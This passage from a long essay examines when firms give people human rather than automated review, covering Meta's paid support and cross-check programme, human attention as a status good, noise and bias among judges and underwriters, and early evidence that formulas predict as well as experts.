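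The same sums apply to a firm that merely neglects its bot. If the bot improved until it was worth $20 to the first group, they would pay at most $5 for an employee, which is less than the employee costs. The firm would have spent money on better software and lost a profitable line of business. Neglect is also much harder to prove than sabotage, because the firm can say good software is difficult to build.

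### Whether Meta has this incentive

Mistaken bans could help Meta sell support in the same way a bad bot would, since more people would pay for it if they feared losing their accounts. But subscriptions bring in little money for a company of Meta's size. Engadget's *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* reports more than 15 million sign-ups to Meta's subscriptions, including trials. If all of them paid $3.99 a month, Meta would receive about $720 million a year, less than half a per cent of its roughly $165 billion revenue in 2024, nearly all of which came from advertising. Some subscribers pay far more than $3.99, but most of the features they get for it have nothing to do with support. Wrongful bans also cost Meta some advertising revenue, because banned users see no advertisements.

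Meta has also improved its free support. McConnell credits the company with launching an AI assistant in 2026 that helps people with account problems and shows them why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. But hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts that May, according to The Next Web.

Cost explains these facts better than deliberate sabotage does. An ordinary user brings Meta a modest amount of advertising revenue a year, and a careful human review of her case could easily use up much of it. Meta can afford to lose her, so it has little reason to pay for good free support.

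### Fees that ration staff

Firms have a respectable reason to charge, since they don't have enough staff to help everyone. When Meta launched its subscription, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the fees would cover the significant cost of direct customer support and would also "pace how many people sign up" so that Meta could maintain quality. If 10,000 people ask a free service for help each day and its staff can deal with 1,000, a business that is losing its income has to wait behind someone with a forgotten password, which a bot could reset. A fee shortens the queue by putting off people with trivial problems.

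Charging a fee also puts off people with serious problems and little money. Meta's plans are especially badly targeted because they bundle human support with features such as clickable links and better placement in searches. A company that wants those features gets access to an agent even if it has no problem, and someone who only wants to recover their photographs has to pay for marketing tools. James Heimers, who works for a customer engagement agency, warned in The Independent against making the fee "a ransom to escape a broken system".

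A firm could instead ration human review by need, as the Oversight Board proposes when it asks Meta to give borderline cases priority. Accusations of child exploitation would be another obvious candidate, because a false one can badly harm the person accused. But the firm would have to work out which cases are borderline, and the software may have given its wrong decision a high confidence score.

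### The limits of competition

Competition discourages a firm from making its free service worse, but only if customers can easily leave. A traveller who resents paying American Airlines $50 can book with Delta. An Instagram user with 70,000 followers can't take them to a rival, so Meta risks much less by treating her badly. A legal right to reach a human agent could protect customers where competition doesn't.

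Refused borrowers fall somewhere in between. They can apply to another lender, and many do. The prospect of losing profitable customers ought to discourage a firm from worsening its free service, but a lender loses almost no profit when people it has already turned away go elsewhere. Only its reputation among future applicants would suffer.

A review fee could affect whom the software refuses. If an underwriter's review costs the lender $40 and sells for $75, the lender makes $35 on each one, so it gains a little by having its software refuse borderline applicants it would otherwise have approved. This is speculative, and a lender would usually make far more from a good loan than from a review. A simple safeguard, similar to Texas's waiver, would be to make the lender refund the $75 whenever its underwriter reversed a refusal. Each mistake that a review uncovered would then cost the lender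 $40 in staff time, which would give it a reason to fix the software.

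## Human attention as a mark of status

If a lender charges $75 for a review by an underwriter, some refused applicants will go without one, and their exclusion could be part of what the others are paying for. An applicant who would pay $75 for a review that few others get, but only $60 if everyone got one, values its exclusiveness at $15. Human review is a status good if a fair number of people would pay more for it when few others get it, even if its speed, quality and chance of reversing the decision stay the same.

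Thorstein Veblen wrote in 1899 about conspicuous consumption, buying expensive things so that other people can see the expense. Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), described positional goods, which are worth less to each owner as more people have them. People can want these goods without wanting to show off. A degree helps a jobseeker less once her rivals have degrees too, and a quiet beach is less pleasant once it gets crowded.

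Human review can be a positional good, worth more to each person when fewer others have it, for practical reasons as well as for status. When only ten candidates will get interviews, a candidate gains more from having a person read her file if nobody reads her rivals' files. A reviewer with five files a day can also give each one more time than a reviewer with fifty. Someone could therefore want to keep others from getting human review without caring about status.

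### Why the rich get more of it

Rich people might get more human attention because they can afford it, or because their cases are worth more to the firm. A bank has a lot to lose by annoying a customer with $2 million on deposit, so it may give her a personal banker whether or not she asks, much as airlines waive telephone fees for frequent flyers. Or people may value exclusivity itself, and the rich can outbid everyone else for it.

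| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The rich can afford it | Poorer people use human review about as much once it is free |
| Their cases are worth more to the firm | Attention follows revenue and the trouble a customer could cause, even if she doesn't know she is getting it |
| People value exclusiveness | Buyers offer less once everyone else can have the same review |

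Nobody seems to have tested whether people value a human review more when few others can get one. A lender could do so by asking refused applicants to bid for a review. It would tell half of them that everyone can bid, and the other half that it has barred most applicants, chosen at random, from bidding. Both groups would need to hear the same reversal rate and waiting time. The second group would also need to know that the choice was random, because they might otherwise assume that a rare review is a better one.

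### Machines for the many

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance, claimed in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that machines process the masses while people process the privileged. An elite law firm, for example, relies on recommendations and face-to-face interviews far more than a fast-food chain does. O'Neil doesn't measure this pattern, but differences in cost would be enough to produce it. A firm choosing one partner can spend days on each candidate, which would be too expensive for a chain filling thousands of jobs.

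In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied how automated decisions affect poor people. In 2006, Indiana hired contractors to automate applications for welfare benefits, replacing local caseworkers with online forms and call centres. A missed telephone interview or an unsigned form could count as a failure to cooperate. Between 2006 and 2008, the state refused more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before. One woman lost her medical cover after missing an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

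Eubanks also examined software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families for the risk of child abuse or neglect, to help staff decide which reports to investigate. The software relies heavily on records of public services. A family that uses publicly funded mental health care appears in those records, while a family that pays a private therapist for the same problem doesn't. The richer family is paying for therapy rather than for human review, but paying privately also keeps it out of the data.

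Lévesque (2024), in *Analog Privilege*, defines her title phrase as an unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal treatment from humans. She thinks it spares people from software that judges them by a few markers without their context, ties their prospects to data about the past, and collects ever more information about them. Her examples include litigants who can afford a lawyer while others make do with legal software. In a shorter article quoted in Techdirt's *How ‘Analog Privilege’ Spares Elites From The Downsides Of Flawed AI*, she adds senior executives, whom headhunters approach personally while ordinary applicants must get past CV-sorting software.

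Most of these examples can be explained without a taste for exclusiveness. Someone who pays to escape a bad system would pay just as much if everyone else escaped it too. The lawyer is a partial exception. A lawsuit has a winner and a loser, so a good lawyer is worth more against an opponent who has only software. That makes the lawyer a positional good in Hirsch's sense, but the client wants to win the case and needn't care how hiring a lawyer looks to others.

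Lévesque also accepts that software can be fairer than the people it replaces, and that legal software improves access to justice overall. For many tenants fighting an eviction, the realistic alternative is no help at all.

### Cross-check

The best-documented case of people escaping automated decisions is Meta's cross-check programme, which gave chosen accounts on Facebook and Instagram extra human review before Meta could remove their posts. The Wall Street Journal revealed its scale in 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, her disclosures showed that the programme covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed.

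After the exposure, Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, explains that Meta was trying to enforce its rules on content about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. Cross-check was meant to prevent the mistaken removals that mattered most.

Meta's lists of protected accounts covered governments and other civic figures, people involved in significant world events, media organisations, businesses and creators (including advertisers), and accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake, that posed a legal risk, or whose content was already under review. Meta considered advertising spending, past mistakes and how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made an error. The Board concluded that a key aim was to avoid provoking people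 who could reach those executives directly or embarrass them in public.

When Meta's systems flagged a listed user's post, the post could go through up to five stages:

1. Software or a human moderator found that it broke the rules.
2. A regional team with knowledge of the local language and context looked at it.
3. A specialist team reviewed it. This team could authorise removal, or make an exception because a post was newsworthy.
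4. The specialist team consulted policy, legal and communications staff.
5. Meta's global leadership decided.

The post stayed online throughout, and the process ended as soon as any reviewer cleared it, so each extra review gave a post that broke the rules another chance to stay up. If each of the four later stages had an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing such a post, at least one would do so about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Real reviewers' decisions aren't independent and few posts reached the highest stage, but extra reviews would still make it more likely that a post was wrongly cleared.

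The reviews were also slow. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. The footballer Neymar posted a video showing intimate images of someone without that person's consent, and people viewed it 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

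Many of the posts did deserve protection. Over the year before the opinion, reviewers found that 30% to 90% of the listed users' flagged posts, depending on the period, hadn't broken the rules.

Ordinary users got a weaker version of this review. From 2021, software also selected posts for review based on features such as their likely reach and the probability that Meta had made a mistake, but the regional teams had to deal with listed accounts first. If nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, it dropped out of the queue and Meta applied the original penalty. Reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of the posts they looked at. Unless the unread posts were much more likely to break the rules, Meta was wrongly penalising many people whose cases it had already flagged as possible mistakes.

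The Board found that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than human rights. Business partners had a clearer route onto the lists than journalists and civil society groups did. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. The Board's 32 recommendations included publishing the criteria for joining, putting users whose speech matters for human rights in a separate queue from business partners, and hiding the most harmful posts during review.

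The R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Meta's Oversight Board that a system like cross-check was valuable and arguably necessary as a supplement to automated review, but that Meta needed to be far more open about it. The list-based part of cross-check continues, and Meta has called it Secondary Sensitive Entity Review since April 2024.

Cross-check is strong evidence that firms give human attention to people whose cases matter to the firm, but weak evidence that those people value being set apart. Meta didn't tell users they were on a list, so they couldn't show off the privilege, and many couldn't even enjoy it privately. The Board wants Meta to publicly mark some protected accounts, including those of politicians and business partners, so that people can hold those users accountable. If Meta did so, other users could come to want the mark for its own sake.

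### Paying more when others can't have it

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested directly whether people value a thing more when others want it and can't get it. In their model, what a good is worth to someone has two parts:

> Value = her own taste for the good + weight × (strongest desire among those who can't have it − her own taste)

The second part counts only when someone without the good wants it more than she does. Suppose a woman would pay $40 for a review on its merits, an excluded applicant would pay $100, and the weight is 0.2. She would then pay $40 + 0.2 × $60 = $52. If the excluded applicant would pay only $30, or if nobody is excluded, she would pay $40.

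In the first experiment, participants said how much they would pay for a T-shirt made specially for the study. When the researchers publicly barred some people at random from buying, the rest offered nearly 50% more. Chicago Booth Review's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* (2021), which describes an earlier draft, reports 95 participants and a median bid of $5 with exclusion, twice the median without it.

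In the second experiment, researchers auctioned a single T-shirt within each group, with 274 participants who could bid up to $15. When the researchers randomly barred two people from a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than people in groups of six with nobody barred, even though people normally bid less when they have fewer rivals. The increase disappeared when participants knew that the people barred wanted the shirt less than they did.

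The other two experiments took place online and offered a print of a painting by one of the researchers. In one, participants named a price for the print in several scenarios, which differed only in how many of three other people might be unable to buy it. Prices rose with the number of people barred, except among participants who knew that the others wanted the print less than they did. Those participants' prices should also have risen if exclusion had simply made the print seem rarer or better.

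In the last experiment, 100 people each gave two prices for a print, one for a sale open to everyone and one for a sale open to only 60 of them, chosen at random. The median price was 50% higher for the restricted sale. A seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to supply would have made more profit by turning away 40 customers.

These experiments tested T-shirts and art prints, not decisions about people, so applying their results to human review is an inference. It looks weak for a car loan, because a refused borrower may never learn how many others wanted an underwriter and couldn't get one, and she probably cares more about getting the car. It is more plausible for a private bank or a members' club, where applicants know that others are excluded. Unlike in Veblen's account, the buyer in this model needn't show off to anyone, but she does have to know that other people are missing out.

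Experiments on art suggest another way that human attention could gain prestige as automation spreads. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) compared how people judge work labelled as human-made or AI-made. Half of the 28 images were lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol, and half were AI imitations of those styles. In a pretest, people generally couldn't tell which were which. Participants still valued art labelled as AI-made 62% lower, according to Columbia Business School. When a human and an AI had worked together, people gave the human more credit if they had first seen art that AI had made alone.

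Human work can therefore look better beside a machine's, even if everyone can have it. A letter from an underwriter might come to feel special in the same way once most applicants get theirs from software. Whether people would pay for that feeling is less clear. Abel and Johnson's readers thought less of a story when it was labelled as AI-written, but they offered almost as much to finish it.

### Exclusive machines and unwelcome people

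Rich people do not consistently avoid machines, and poor people are not consistently short of human contact, so human attention is not a mark of status in general.

Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, runs a fund called Medallion in which computer models choose the trades. Many rich investors would love to have these models manage their money because the returns have been extraordinary, but the fund has been closed to nearly everyone except the firm's employees for about two decades. Automated border lanes are a more ordinary example of access to a machine as a privilege. Lévesque notes that they began as a perk for elite frequent flyers, who could skip the queue for a human officer, and later opened to anyone who passes a background check and pays about $100.

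Poor people often get more human attention than they want. In the 1960s, Barbara James, a mother in the Bronx, refused to let a welfare caseworker inspect her home, though she offered to answer questions elsewhere. In 1971, the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could stop her benefits for refusing. Lévesque cites an estimate that child welfare services investigate 53% of Black American children at some point, compared with 28% of white children. The investigators have wide discretion, and few parents would consider their visits a privilege.

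In US tax audits, a poor worker whose tax credit looks doubtful usually gets letters and may struggle to reach a person, while a very rich taxpayer can expect a team of specialists to examine her finances. The rich taxpayer gets far more human attention because more money is at stake, but she would gladly do without it, while the poor worker might badly want someone to read her documents.

Rich people seem to have more choice over whether a human or a machine serves them. Lévesque's own scheme allows for this, since in it powerful people opt into systems that help them and out of systems that harm them, while others are stuck inside the harmful ones or shut out of the helpful ones. By that standard, a billionaire who invests through an algorithm and settles his disputes through a lawyer is being consistent. We can infer little about his status from whether a human or a machine does the work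 until we know whether he could have had the other.

### Who complains about the machine

Even if nobody values human review for its exclusiveness, giving it only to influential people could make the automated system worse for everyone else. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He argued that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries partly because the customers who would have complained most effectively had switched to the lorries. Losing their custom didn't force the railway to improve either, because it could rely on public money.

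Cross-check comes close to a policy of removing effective complainers. Suppose software wrongly deletes posts by 10,000 people, 50 of whom are famous enough to interest a newspaper. By protecting those 50, the platform prevents only 0.5% of the mistakes but nearly all of the bad publicity. It also loses no revenue, because the famous users escape the automated process but stay on the platform. Meta therefore faces even less pressure than the railway did from the lorries.

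Human review costs money, which gives a firm some reason to improve its software so that it needs fewer reviewers. Reviewers' corrections could also help everyone if engineers used them to find the software's errors. But the firm would have to keep track of its mistakes, and Meta's Oversight Board couldn't establish that Meta was doing so. The Board agreed that Meta needed ways to catch errors, but said they should "benefit all users and not just a select few", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Meta Oversight Board calls for overhaul of controversial 'cross-check' system for VIPs*.

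Hirschman's argument is about the people who complain most effectively, and they aren't always rich or famous. Cross-check came under scrutiny because an employee leaked documents and a newspaper published them. Benefit claimants in Indiana had none of the influence of Meta's listed users, but they and their advocates complained until the governor cancelled the main contract in 2009, about two years after the automated system started running.

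## How human deciders go wrong

A loan applicant who pays for a human underwriter, or is given one because the bank wants to keep her happy, is subject to the mistakes that underwriters make. Researchers have studied such mistakes for about a century. In New Jersey in 1932, criminologists compared judges who received their cases at random. The harshest sent 57.7% of convicted defendants to prison and the most lenient 33.6%, according to Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*. The criminologists also described an experiment in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers marked the same exam and gave it marks ranging from 28 to 92.

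### Two kinds of error

Bias and noise both make judgements less accurate, and a simple equation combines them:

> Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between each judgement and the right answer. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter around that average.

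A rule that is always 10 units too high has a bias of 10 and no noise, so it scores 10² + 0² = 100. A group of people who are right on average, but whose judgements scatter with a standard deviation of 15, scores 0² + 15² = 225, which is more than twice as bad. If their judgements were also 10 units too high on average, the group would score 325.

People who are right on average can still judge individual cases badly. If one appraiser values a $200,000 house at $185,000 and another at $215,000, their average is correct, but each is wrong by $15,000, and the seller deals with only one of them. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist told Nesterak that he suspects noise often causes more error than bias does.

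The numbers in the example are invented, so they don't show that rules beat people. A real rule's figures will also be too high for some people and too low for others, because the rule leaves out relevant facts. The equation suits prices and scores better than yes-or-no decisions, for which researchers usually count how often two deciders disagree.

### Insurance quotes

A firm can measure noise without knowing the right answers by giving several employees the same case and comparing their decisions. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that in an audit of one insurer, the median difference was 55% between two underwriters' prices for the same policy and 43% between two adjusters' payouts for the same claim. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 senior executives in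 various industries how much variation they would expect, and the median answer was 10%.

Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of two quotes, $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200, or 55% of their $13,100 average. The two mistakes don't cancel out, because the insurer may lose money on the cheaper policy and lose the other customer to a competitor.

In an earlier article, also called *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe audits of two financial firms. About 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar figure on two to four cases. On average, two employees' figures differed by 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second. Executives had expected 5% to 10%. People with at least five years in the job disagreed with each other about as much as everyone else did.

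Experience may not help these professionals because they rarely find out whether they were right. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and almost never learns what became of someone she refused. The employees were working on test cases with no customer waiting, so they may have taken less care than usual, but carelessness is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

People also disagree with themselves. Kahneman and colleagues cite research in which pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. When software developers estimated the same task on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

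### Asylum judges

Real cases are harder to study than test cases because no two are identical. A judge who refuses most applicants may simply have received weak claims. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a clerk randomly assigns several hundred cases to each of two judges in the same building, both should get about the same mixture of strong and weak claims, so a large gap between their refusal rates must come from the judges. Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that use differences between deciders in this way, on subjects from foster care to patents.

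*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges and 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, who hear many claims before those claims reach a court. In Miami, Colombians had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer.

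Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out what a gap like this implies. If two judges would grant shares *p* and *q* of the same cases, then:

> Smallest possible share of disagreements = |*p* − *q*|
>
> Largest possible share = the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*

The two Miami judges would therefore disagree about 83% to 93% of Colombian cases. But judges with equal grant rates may still disagree, because two judges who each grant half of all claims might grant the same half or opposite halves.

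Disagreement can be common even where judges grant few claims. *Judicial Errors*, a working paper on Canadian refugee appeals, estimates that deciders disagree about at least 17% of cases, although they approve only 14% on average. If two judges each approve 14% of cases and disagree about 17%, both would approve 5.5%, and each would approve another 8.5% that the other would refuse. About 61% of the people who win before one judge would therefore have lost before the other. The Canadian deciders' work got better as they gained experience and worse as their workload grew. By contrast, the professionals at the two financial firms disagreed about as much however long they had been in the job.

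American immigration judges still differ enormously in how often they grant asylum. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a non-profit research centre that analyses court records, covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. Grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% among judges in San Francisco, and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These are the extremes in courts with dozens of judges, so two judges picked at random would usually be much closer together. But chance can't explain the extremes. TRAC leaves out judges with fewer than 100 decisions, and luck in which cases a judge gets would rarely move a rate based on 100 cases by more than ten percentage points.

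However, cases may not be randomly assigned if judges specialise. TRAC's *Judge Sarah Hartnett* (2026) profiles a Houston judge who refused 49% of the 100 claims she decided, while judges across her court refused 86.1%. More than half of her applicants came from Venezuela or Nicaragua, and 94% had lawyers, so her cases may have been unusually strong.

US immigration judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The rate rose partly because the government has replaced many judges, but of 130 judges who had served since 2021, three-quarters were also denying a larger share of claims than before. If every judge denies nearly every claim, the differences between judges will shrink, but that won't show that their decisions have become more accurate. As Fischman points out, two judges who get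 every case wrong in the same way are perfectly consistent, and appointing a third who gets every case right would make their court less consistent.

### Why reasonable judges disagree

Judges can agree about the facts and still reach different decisions. Chyn and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a judge deciding whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. The judge detains him if the chance that he will abscond or commit a crime is at least:

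> Threshold = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here, *a* is how bad the judge thinks it is to release someone who goes on to offend, *b* how bad it is to jail someone who would have behaved, and *c* how good it is to jail someone who would have offended. A judge who sets these at 3, 1 and 1 has a threshold of 20%. One who sets them at 1, 2 and 1 has a threshold of 50%. If both think a defendant has a 30% chance of offending, the first jails him and the second releases him.

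Two judges can both have the facts right and still disagree about how to weigh a crime against a wrongful detention. Better information won't settle that disagreement, so the defendant's freedom still depends on which judge he gets.

Differences between judges' averages can also hide much larger differences in particular cases. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* cites research in which the average prison sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years on the same case. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, by Anderson, Kling and Stith, found that in 1986–87 the average sentences of two typical US federal judges differed by only about 17%, or 4.9 months. These findings are compatible, because a judge who is hard on fraudsters and soft on drug dealers can have an ordinary average.

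### Bias in hiring and bail

The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters tested for bias by sending about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They assigned names at random, so the applicants' qualifications were equal on average. Their 2022 article reports that employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

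The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of that gap in replies. Men and women got about the same number of replies overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Companies with more centralised recruiting tended to discriminate less against Black applicants, perhaps because fewer managers could follow their own inclinations. The researchers couldn't see who had rejected each application, and many large employers filter applications with software, so people may not be responsible for the whole gap.

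Bias is harder to measure in bail decisions because real defendants differ in more than their names. Judges might release white defendants more often because the groups differ in how likely they are to miss their court date, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. In a 2022 study of New York City, David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull addressed this problem using the random assignment of cases to judges. The most lenient judges release nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to what it would be if all defendants were released. By estimating this rate separately for Black and white defendants, the economists could compare release rates for people who posed the same risk. They found that about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates remained after accounting for risk.

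### The hungry judges

The most famous example of an irrelevant influence on human decisions is probably wrong, or at least badly exaggerated. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges, who stopped twice a day to eat. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges say no because it is easier, though they couldn't tell whether food or rest revived the judges.

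The interpretation offered by Danziger and his co-authors assumes that the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard examined how the parole boards worked and replied that the order wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

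Andreas Glöckner found another problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore tend to end the session with quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce a good part of the decline even if hunger had no effect.

The effect is also implausibly large. The psychologist Daniël Lakens put it at about two standard deviations, roughly four times the fairness gap between algorithms and managers in Newman's first experiment. If missing a snack affected people that much, they would presumably have already noticed surgery and driving becoming more dangerous every day before lunch. Kahneman and colleagues still listed the time since someone's last meal among the things that sway judgement, but this study is weak support for that.

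The more believable influences on human decisions have smaller effects. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted the previous claim. The researchers think the judges expected good and bad claims to alternate more than they do, like a gambler who thinks red is due after a run of black.

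### The case for discretion

A person can take in facts that nobody has put in the file. A lawyer quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had clients who were illiterate and spoke no English, yet they explained very effectively through an interpreter why they were afraid to go home. That is one lawyer's experience, but a study of an online lending site provides stronger evidence. Ordinary people on the site decided whether to fund strangers' loans, and the interest rates they set predicted defaults 45% more accurately than the borrowers' exact credit scores, which the lenders couldn't see. The lenders could see other financial details, so only part of this advantage came from information such as what borrowers wrote about themselves.

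Meeting someone can also make a judgement worse. In experiments by Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson, students predicted other students' grades less accurately after interviewing them than when they used previous grades alone. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers at random, and the interviewers didn't notice. Meeting someone therefore seems most useful when she has a specific relevant fact to offer, such as why her income fell, and least useful when the decider is just forming an impression.

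People can also notice when a rule doesn't fit. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, a formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Kahneman and colleagues, who want far more use of rules, agree that managers should be able to overrule them in clear-cut cases and that rules may not work where the relevant facts are too varied to code. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly a rule can go wrong when nobody checks whether it makes sense for people with irregular earnings. These examples show that rules have exceptions, but they don't show that people can reliably recognise them.

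In 1984, Congress passed a law that led to binding sentencing guidelines for American federal judges, which restricted their discretion. Anderson and colleagues found that the typical difference between two judges' average sentences then fell from 17% to about 11%. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and Kahneman says the differences between judges returned to roughly their earlier level. The judges were happier and thought they could now do justice in each case. That may be true in some cases, but their satisfaction isn't evidence of it.

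Some people alarmed by inconsistency still want to keep discretion. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and stronger, more independent appeals, and reject quotas for how many claims each judge should grant. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a reply to them by the law professor Stephen Legomsky, who warns that drastic cures may be worse than some inconsistency. *(De)Noise*, by Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), adds that variation can carry useful information about people's differing knowledge and moral views. That is a good argument for having several people decide a case together, but it offers less reassurance to an applicant whose case is decided by one person.

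Finally, a person can give reasons and answer for them. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to justify their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. If they know that person's views, they tend to conform to them. Having to give reasons isn't enough to make decisions consistent. Immigration judges give reasons and applicants can appeal, yet judges' grant rates within the San Francisco court alone differ by more than 90 percentage points. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones. Kahneman thinks people build a simple, coherent story about a case and then mistake its coherence for a sign that they are right. A stated reason is still useful to a refused applicant if it contains an error she can point out to someone with the power to correct it.

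### One decision, never the spread

The people being judged rarely see this inconsistency. Kahneman and colleagues tell of a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm, got very different quotes, and took the business elsewhere. Almost nobody else can make that comparison. A refused applicant sees one decision by one person, usually with a plausible explanation, and can't tell from it whether someone else in the same office would have approved her.

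Kahneman thinks bias is easier to spot because people can recognise it in a single decision, as when an employer turns a woman down for being a woman. That is true of blatant cases, but a Black applicant who hears nothing from an employer can't tell whether she is one of the roughly two in a hundred who would have got a reply with a different name. Kline and his co-authors needed tens of thousands of applications to find the gap.

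Even the deciders may not know how harsh they are. Until 2006, immigration judges couldn't compare their own denial rates with their colleagues', according to TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024). Bookey and Henderson (2025) note that the government still has no public database of the immigration courts' decisions. People who lose because they drew a harsh official have no shared formula to complain about, whereas the victims of software that applies one bad formula to everybody have the same complaint and can find each other, as the Australians who sued over Robodebt did.

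Assigning cases to judges at random at least gives everyone the same chance of a lenient judge. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, accepts that this makes outcomes partly random, but defends it as a fair way to share out the best judges, who are scarce.

A borrower who pays for an underwriter is in a similar lottery. The applicant to whom a loan was worth $2,000 had a 30% chance of approval with the software and 36% with an underwriter. That 36% could be the average of two underwriters, one who approves 12% of applicants like her and one who approves 60%. Before any fee, she would be $360 worse off on average with the stricter underwriter than with the software, and $600 better off with the more lenient one. The lender could work out both approval rates from its records in an afternoon, but she will probably never know that they differ.

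## Machines and people judged on the same cases

A borrower who is assigned a strict underwriter might have done better with the software. To find out whether a person or the software is more accurate, researchers have to give both the same cases and then check what happened. Psychologists have made such comparisons since the 1950s, and the people usually haven't been more accurate.

### Formulas and clinicians

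In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would finish a training course or break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Psychologists call a prediction clinical when a person weighs the facts in her head, and mechanical when a fixed rule combines them.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. If clinicians got 60 cases in 100 right, for example, a formula would get about 66. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they were about equally accurate. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal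 (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl call the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical one. That is a slight overstatement if clinicians were substantially better in as many as one study in six.

The formulas' advantage seems to come from how they combine facts. People are good at gathering information but weigh it differently from one case to the next, while a formula always gives a missed payment the same weight. An underwriter who learns why a borrower's income fell might therefore do best to correct the file and rerun the software.

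### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known modern comparison, examines bail decisions for roughly 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them before trial and jailed the rest. About 15% of those released failed to return to court. New York law required judges to consider only that risk, so the paper mainly uses "crime" to mean failure to appear, though it also looks at new arrests.

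The researchers trained a model on each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, leaving out race and sex. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. They then tested it on defendants it hadn't seen, ranked them by predicted risk, and simulated a policy of jailing the riskiest first.

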